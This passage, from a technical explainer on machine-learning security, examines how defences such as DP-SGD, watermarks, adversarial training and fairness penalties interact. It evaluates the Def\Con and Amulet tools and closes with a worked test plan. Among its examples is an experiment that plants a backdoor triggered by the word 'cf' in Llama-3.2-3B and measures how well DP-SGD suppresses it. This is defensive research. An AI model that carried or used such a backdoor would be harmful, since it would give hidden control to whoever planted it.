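A copy trained only on these two points might put the boundary halfway between them, at $3,550. The attacker can correct this by asking for the counterfactual of the $4,100 applicant. If the answer is $4,099, the boundary must lie between $4,099 and $4,100. *DualCF* (2022) uses such pairs to reduce errors in the copied boundary and needs far fewer queries than earlier attacks.

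This attack would work equally well on a model that had memorised nothing, because the attacker needs only the boundary. The arrow rule doesn't cover it either, since the survey lists no factor that explanations and model extraction share.

### Missing factors and causes

Duddu and colleagues name 11 pairs that their rule doesn't cover, about a quarter of the 42 for which they found earlier evidence:

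- Adversarial training with poisoning, model theft or unequal treatment.
- Outlier removal with evasion or poisoning.
- Differential privacy with poisoning or unequal treatment.
- Fairness constraints with poisoning.
- Explanations with evasion, poisoning or model theft.

In most of these pairs, the survey lists too few relevant factors for a confident prediction. Duddu and colleagues say the rule agrees with earlier experiments in most cases but give no count. They also write that overfitting and memorisation are enough to explain every interaction in their survey, while leaving open whether other causes exist. The exceptions don't refute the claim about causes, because the list of factors may be incomplete. But if every wrong prediction can be attributed to a missing factor, no experiment could refute the claim.

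They also warn that their framework shows correlation, not causation. Some experiments in the individual cases come closer to showing cause, because the researchers changed one thing and measured the effect on the risk. For example, Song and colleagues tested a penalty that made robustness generalise better, and Carlini and colleagues deleted the pictures that most influenced an exposed one. Both experiments support a role for overfitting or memorisation.

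For language models, Meng and colleagues' experiments with shared neurons suggest a cause other than overfitting or memorisation. Memorisation probably matters when a model reveals email addresses, but there is no obvious reason why memorising particular records should make it agree with stereotypes after privacy training. Duddu and colleagues suggest using dataset size and model capacity to extend their framework to generative models, but these factors would hardly distinguish two defences applied to the same model.

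Overfitting and memorisation explain the federated learning case least well. Secure aggregation hides individual updates from the server, so the server can't identify a malicious client, however much training data the model has memorised. This conflict exists even before the first round of training has changed the model.

Privacy noise makes filtering harder for a similar reason. Model capacity matters only because a larger model has more parameters to which noise must be added. Memorisation is relevant only to backdoors for rare inputs, which honest clients' updates do little to correct.

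The survey covers robust aggregation, as a form of outlier removal, but not secure aggregation. In June 2026, SSG still called the role of overfitting and memorisation a conjecture. It explains conflicts between defences separately, by when each is applied and whether one interferes with how another works.

### Attackers who help one another

In 2026, Duddu and colleagues extended the arrow rule to attackers who collude. One attacker might poison the training data so that another can extract private information, as in Tramèr and colleagues' attack on membership privacy. Or one attacker might query the trained model and pass what they learn to another.

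For poisoning, the researchers kept three of the original factors: tail length, differences between datasets, and differences between subgroups. They dropped boundary distance and stable features because these were underexplored. For attacks on a finished model, they introduced four factors that describe the attackers' knowledge: the quality of their data, its similarity to the training data, how closely their stand-in model matches the target's behaviour, and how closely it matches the target's design.

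They tested five combinations with no earlier experiments. The table gives one result for each.

| First attack → second attack | Measure for the second attack | Alone | After the first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning → model extraction | Accuracy of the copy, CIFAR-100 | 56.1% | 34.8% |
| Model extraction → distribution inference | Accuracy in telling a 45% share of men from 55%, CelebA | 70.0% | 98.0% to 99.0% |
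| Reconstruction → membership inference | Members identified at a 1% false-positive rate | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Reconstruction → attribute inference | Ranking score (0.5 is guessing), CelebA | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Reconstruction → distribution inference | Accuracy in telling a 50% share from 90%, CelebA | 63.4% | 87.7% |

All five results went in the predicted direction, including the first, that poisoning would make a model harder to copy. With 5% poisoning, the copy agreed with the target on 40.1% of pictures instead of 66.6%, which gives that prediction some support. However, the copy was still about as accurate as the target, whose own accuracy had fallen from 62.2% to 33.7%. A model this inaccurate may be harder to imitate for reasons unrelated to tail length, which the researchers didn't measure. Their text gives the poisoning rates as 0.05% to 0.2%, but the results list 5% to 20%.

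The membership result is also weak. The number of members identified, out of 1,000 tested, rose from 15 to 35. On the other CIFAR dataset, it rose from 25 to 28. Both gains shrank when the attacker replaced three quarters of their data with reconstructed records, possibly because the reconstructions were inexact.

The improvements in distribution inference are much larger and don't depend on the original explanation. An attacker with a close copy of the target, or some of its training data, can build better shadow models whether or not the target overfits. Four of the five tests therefore concern what the attackers know, and only the poisoning test uses a factor linked to memorisation.

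Duddu and colleagues add that some attackers have nothing to gain from collusion. Someone who can already see the model's parameters doesn't need a copy from an extraction attack, and someone who holds all the training data doesn't need reconstructed records.

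## Predicting and testing which defences can be combined

A developer who needs several defences can try to predict which ones will conflict, design a single training method that includes them all, or train models with different combinations and attack them. Prediction takes by far the least computation.

### The stage rule

Developers can apply a defence before training by changing the data, during training by changing the loss or the updates, or after training by changing the finished model, its inputs or its outputs. In 2023, Yaghini and others used a simple rule under which two defences conflict if they are applied at the same stage and are otherwise compatible.

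The rule misses some conflicts and predicts others that don't occur. It predicts that a backdoor watermark can be combined with adversarial training, because the watermark goes into the data before training and adversarial training happens during it. But Szyller and Asokan found that the watermark made the model less robust. The rule also predicts that a model watermark and a dataset watermark will conflict, because both go into the data before training. But when Duddu and colleagues combined them on two image datasets, both watermarks worked almost perfectly.

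### Def\Con's four questions

Duddu and colleagues designed a procedure called Def\Con that also considers how the defences work. The developer answers up to four questions about an earlier and a later defence:

1. Do they belong to the same stage? If so, go to question 2. If not, go to question 3.
2. Does the later defence change the whole model or the whole dataset? If so, predict a conflict, because it may overwrite what the earlier one did. If it changes only some records or answers, or nothing at all, predict no conflict.
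3. Does the earlier defence rely on a risk, as a watermark may rely on a backdoor? If not, predict no conflict. If so, go to question 4.
4. Does the later defence reduce that risk, even as a side effect? If so, predict a conflict. If not, predict none.

For example, a developer who plans to apply a backdoor watermark and then adversarial training skips to question 3, because the two defences belong to different stages. The watermark relies on a backdoor, and Duddu and colleagues hold that adversarial training suppresses backdoors, so the developer predicts a conflict.

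This verdict is right, but the reason for it is doubtful. In Szyller and Asokan's experiments, the watermark survived and robustness suffered, and Weng and colleagues found that adversarial training can strengthen a backdoor. To answer question 4, the developer therefore has to know the cross-risk effects already. If nobody has measured them, the developer has to guess, perhaps using the arrow rule for overfitting and memorisation, and a wrong guess can make Def\Con's prediction wrong.

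If a fairness penalty during training replaces adversarial training, the answers are the same until question 4. The pair passes that question because a fairness penalty isn't known to reduce backdoors. In the experiment, the watermark still worked on 98.9% of test pictures. The difference in error rates between the sexes was exactly zero in every run, which is suspicious because the fairness penalty alone had left a difference of 10.9 points.

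### How accurate the predictions are

Duddu and colleagues first checked Def\Con against eight pairs with published results. They then tested 30 new pairs, running each five times. They used a small network for Fashion-MNIST and a larger one for UTKFace, which predicted from a small face photograph whether the person was under 30. They tested fairness only on UTKFace, because Fashion-MNIST has no groups of people to compare. They counted a pair as a conflict if either defence did worse on either dataset than it had alone.

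They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of a rule's accuracy on compatible pairs and its accuracy on conflicting pairs. This prevents a rule from scoring well just because most pairs are compatible. A rule that labelled every pair compatible would be right for 22 of the 30 new pairs, or 73%, but its balanced accuracy would be (100% + 0%) / 2 = 50%.

| Pairs | Rule | Compatible pairs recognised | Conflicts recognised | Balanced accuracy |
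|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 known | Stage rule | 4 of 5 | 0 of 3 | 40% |
| 8 known | Def\Con | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 90% |
| 30 new | Stage rule | 16 of 22 | 0 of 8 | 36% |
| 30 new | Def\Con | 22 of 22 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
| 30 new, after retuning | Def\Con | 23 of 23 | 5 of 7 | 86% |

SSG summarises these results as 7 of 8 and 27 of 30 correct predictions. But 27 correct predictions give a balanced accuracy of 81%, not the published 86%. The higher figure comes from counting 28 as correct, after changing the settings of one conflicting pair until the conflict disappeared. SSG also reports 18 correct predictions for the stage rule on the new pairs, although its breakdown gives 16.

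The stage rule is a weak baseline, since it correctly identified none of the conflicts and did worse than calling every pair compatible. The eight known pairs are also a weak test, because Duddu and colleagues used earlier studies to revise Def\Con's design. One of Def\Con's seven correct predictions depends on a debatable label, for a fairness method and a privacy method that both act on the data before training. Duddu and colleagues treat these two methods as changing only some records, but elsewhere describe such methods as transforming the whole dataset. Under the second description, Def\Con would predict a conflict at question 2 and be right on six of the eight pairs.

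The 30 new pairs provide better evidence, but many of them were easy to predict. Thirteen include an explanation method or a fingerprint, which leaves the model unchanged and so can't damage the other defence. All five conflicts that Def\Con recognised combine a backdoor-style watermark with a method for removing backdoors. In two of these pairs, the watermark and the attacker's backdoor were the same white patch, so removing one predictably removed the other.

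### The wrong predictions

The three conflicts that Def\Con missed are more informative:

- **A fairness penalty, then dataset inference.** The fingerprint stopped working on UTKFace, with a p-value of 0.68 where it needed less than 0.05. Duddu and colleagues suspect that fairness training moved the decision boundary, which the fingerprint depends on. Questions 3 and 4 check only whether the later defence harms the earlier one, and here the harm went the other way.
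- **Adversarial training, then pruning.** Pruning deletes parts of the model that seem to carry a backdoor. It cut accuracy on adversarial examples from 77% to 46% on Fashion-MNIST and from 37% to zero on UTKFace. Question 2 covers this kind of damage, but only when both defences belong to the same stage.
- **A dataset watermark, then an API watermark.** With an API watermark, the provider deliberately gives wrong answers to a few queries (0.2% in these tests), so that anyone who trains a copy on the answers also copies the mistakes. On UTKFace, the share of mistakes that the copy reproduced fell from 78% to 62%. Other settings raised it to 70%, which the researchers accepted because the results varied so much between runs. This is the retuned pair.

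Asking question 2 about every pair would catch the pruning conflict, but it would also cause false alarms. For example, it would flag a fairness penalty combined with a backdoor watermark because the penalty changes the whole model, but the watermark survived.

Among the known pairs, Def\Con wrongly predicted that radioactive data and DP-SGD would conflict. Szyller and Asokan had classed the two as compatible, but with a stricter threshold the prediction would have been right.

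### Conflicts within one stage

Duddu and colleagues left out ten pairs in which both defences act during training. These include every combination of adversarial training, DP-SGD and a fairness penalty, which are among the pairs developers are most likely to want. Def\Con predicts a conflict for all ten. The experiments on the 38 pairs did not test this kind of prediction, so its accuracy is unknown.

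The nearest evidence comes from language models. In *Defenses at Odds*, Meng and colleagues retrained or edited whole models with one defence after another, so question 2 would predict a conflict in all 144 of their tests. They found conflicts in only 57, so predicting one every time looks far too pessimistic. The share depended heavily on which defence came first, with conflicts in 30 of the 48 tests that began with a fairness defence but only 9 of the 48 that began with a privacy defence.

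A developer also can't use Question 2 to decide which of two such defences to apply first, because it predicts a conflict in either order. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) found that the order substantially changed the results of combining knowledge editing, unlearning and model compression, and that compression made the other interventions less effective.

### Lost accuracy

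Def\Con does not account for the accuracy lost when defences are combined. On UTKFace, a fairness penalty followed by pruning was predicted to be compatible and passed the test, but the model was only 67% accurate, compared with 80% for an undefended one. The researchers still consider the pair usable because they compare it with the less accurate of the two defences alone, which was pruning at 65%. A developer would care more about the 13-point drop from the undefended model.

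### Three or more defences

Def\Con checks larger combinations pair by pair. If several defences share a stage, the developer tries them in different orders and discards any order that contains a conflict. This means each stage can include only one defence that changes the whole model or dataset, and that defence must come first. The developer then checks whether any defence relies on a risk that a later-stage defence reduces, and rejects the combination if even one pair conflicts.

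Testing defences in pairs can miss the combined effect of three or more. Suppose a developer will accept a loss of up to ten points in watermark accuracy. Two other defences might each reduce it by six points, so each would pass when tested with the watermark alone, but using all three together could reduce it by twelve.

Duddu and colleagues tested six combinations of three defences and reported that all of them worked. But one result on Fashion-MNIST, the error of an explanation method (lower is better), looks like a joint effect.

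| Defences | Explanation error |
|---|---|
| Explanations alone | 0.12 |
| With an API watermark | 0.11 |
| With adversarial training | 0.22 |
| With both | 0.96 |

Neither pair's results point to an eightfold rise. The effect didn't recur on UTKFace, where the error was 0.17 with both defences and 0.15 with adversarial training alone. The rise could also be a mistake in the paper, which reports identical Fashion-MNIST results for two other combinations that should differ. Repeating the experiment would settle the question with little effort.

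### Joint optimisation

Developers can also design one training method that pursues several goals at once, usually by adding a term to the loss for each defence. For robustness and fairness, this might be

total loss = ordinary loss + a × loss on altered inputs + b × difference between groups

Raising a gives more weight to robustness, and raising b gives more to fairness. Training then looks for parameters that do reasonably well on all the objectives, whereas a defence applied later may undo an earlier one. Joint optimisation can therefore help with the pairs that Def\Con rejects because both defences act during training. Duddu and colleagues describe a method by Yaghini and others that adds a demographic-parity penalty to DP-SGD. The method measures fairness on public data, so the penalty uses none of the privacy budget.

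The developer has to find good values for a and b, usually by trial and error. Trying five values of each takes 25 training runs, and a third term would raise this to 125. Duddu and colleagues found that earlier methods did not work well with more than two defences. Some of the methods work only for simple models such as logistic regression. Fingerprints can't be included without modification because they don't involve training the protected model.

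A joint method also does nothing about risks that its loss leaves out. The formula above has no term for membership inference, which both adversarial training and fairness constraints can make easier.

### Testing with Amulet

Direct testing can find risks that a developer didn't think to include. Waheed and colleagues built the Amulet library for such testing. It covers eight risks: evasion, poisoning, model theft, membership inference, attribute inference, data reconstruction, distribution inference and unequal treatment of groups. Its defences include adversarial training, outlier removal, watermarking, fingerprinting, DP-SGD and a fairness method.

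Nearly all of Amulet's attacks accept any model in a standard format. A developer can therefore train a model with adversarial training, run an attack that copies it through queries, and compare the result with that of the same attack on an undefended model. Poisoning is an exception because the attacker has to change the data before training.

Waheed and colleagues used Amulet to study three little-known effects on image and census data:

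- **Adversarial training and attribute inference.** On census data, larger perturbation budgets raised the attack's accuracy by about two points, from 58.6% to 60.6% for race and from 65.1% to 67.4% for sex. The researchers treat changes below five points as insignificant. Results on face photographs were inconsistent, and the defended models there weren't very robust.
- **Adversarial training and model theft.** On Fashion-MNIST, the copy agreed with the original on 92% of pictures at the smallest perturbation budget and 96% at the largest. Waheed and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may make models easier to copy, but this table has no result for an undefended model. In their outlier experiment, copies of undefended models agreed with the originals on 93% of Fashion-MNIST pictures and 99% of census records, so any increase is small or absent.
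- **Outlier removal and model theft.** Deleting 40% of the census records cut the model's accuracy from 84.6% to 77.6%, but the copy still agreed with it 99% of the time.

A further experiment shows that a single test can mislead. Waheed and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-3.2-3B, a three-billion-parameter language model, while training it to judge whether film reviews were positive. The trigger was the meaningless word "cf". They then repeated the training with DP-SGD. The table gives the backdoor's success rate for different numbers of poisoned records out of 67,349.

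| Poisoned records | No defence | DP-SGD, ε = 8 | DP-SGD, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4% | 2.4% | 1.3% |
| 67 | 98.9% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| 673 | 99.95% | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| 3,367 | 100% | 97.3% | 98.6% |

DP-SGD would appear to stop backdoors in a test with only 67 poisoned records, but to do nothing in a test with only 3,367. Waheed and colleagues link this pattern to group privacy, the limit on the combined effect of several records. But for 67 records and ε = 1, that limit is a factor of e^67, which is too large to rule anything out. Gradient clipping may explain the protection better. According to Waheed and colleagues, Hong and colleagues attributed DP-SGD's benefit against poisoning to clipping alone.

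Amulet can't yet combine two defences that both act during training, so it is better at finding cross-risk effects than conflicts between defences. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that tests combinations directly. It packages each defence as a separate module, runs the modules in different combinations and reuses intermediate results to save computation. Across about 700 combinations, Sharma and colleagues found that interactions depended on the stage at which each defence acts and the order of defences within a stage.

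The tool includes only 11 of the 35 defences surveyed. Published code is often hard to integrate because it assumes a particular dataset or file format. For example, an outlier detector may only label suspicious records, so someone has to write code to delete them before training. Direct testing therefore takes a lot of engineering as well as computation.

### Costs and blind spots

| Approach | Main cost | What it can miss |
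|---|---|---|
| Prediction with Def\Con | A little reading | Lost accuracy, the size of any conflict, joint effects, and causes outside its questions |
| Joint optimisation | A new training method and many runs to tune it | Risks that the loss leaves out |
| Direct testing | Training and attacking many models | Stronger attacks, and problems that appear only with other data or settings |

Def\Con seems better suited to choosing which combinations to test than to approving them. A predicted conflict is a good reason to look for a different version of one defence. A pass is weaker evidence, because three of the 25 new pairs that Def\Con passed conflicted before retuning. Joint optimisation makes most sense when both defences have to act during training and no substitute exists.

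### A test plan for three defences

Suppose a company is training a model that uses a photograph of a skin lesion to decide whether to refer the patient to a specialist. The company wants to protect the patients in its training data with DP-SGD. It also wants people with cancer to have the same chance of referral whatever their skin tone, and a backdoor watermark to identify stolen copies of the model.

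**1. The company sets limits before training.** It might require ε to be at most 3, accuracy to be within three points of an undefended model's, and referral rates for people with cancer to differ by at most five points between skin tones. For the watermark, it might require the model to give the assigned answer for at least 80 of 100 trigger pictures. With two possible answers, an unrelated model would do this by chance less than once in a billion times.

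**2. Checking the pairs.** A fairness penalty would act during training, as DP-SGD does, so Def\Con predicts a conflict. The company can instead adjust the referral threshold for each skin-tone group after training, using separate data so that the adjustment reveals nothing more about the training patients. Def\Con also predicts a conflict between the watermark and DP-SGD. An API watermark would avoid this conflict but would deliberately give some patients wrong answers. The company could instead train on the trigger pictures separately, without clipping or noise, which largely restored the watermark on two of Szyller and Asokan's three datasets.

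**3. Training every combination.** The company needs four versions of the model: one with neither DP-SGD nor the watermark, one with only DP-SGD, one with only the watermark, and one with both. Training each version five times produces 20 models. Adjusting the thresholds doesn't require retraining, so testing each model with and without the adjustment covers all eight combinations.

**4. Attacking the models.** The company should measure accuracy and referral rates for each skin tone, and check whether the watermark survives if a thief trains the model further. None of the three defences targets evasion, but the company should test it too, because DP-SGD can make a model easier to fool. It should include an attack that doesn't use gradients. For membership inference, it can run LiRA on the undefended model and the final one, and report the results for each skin tone. This may need more computation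 than all the other tests, since an earlier evaluation of LiRA on CIFAR-10 used 256 shadow models.

**5. Comparing all three defences with each pair**

Suppose the model gives each person a score between 0 and 1 and refers anyone whose score is above the threshold. The made-up scores below are for a typical trigger picture with the assigned answer "refer".

| Defences | Score | Threshold | Answer |
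|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 0.99 | 0.5 | Refer |
| Watermark and adjusted threshold | 0.99 | 0.6 | Refer |
| Watermark and DP-SGD | 0.55 | 0.5 | Refer |
| All three | 0.55 | 0.6 | Don't refer |

The watermark works in both pairs but fails when the company uses all three defences. If half of the trigger pictures have the answer "refer", the model might match only about 50 of the 100, no better than an unrelated model. The company could train the model for longer on the trigger pictures to raise their scores, but it would then have to repeat the accuracy, fairness and evasion tests on the new model.
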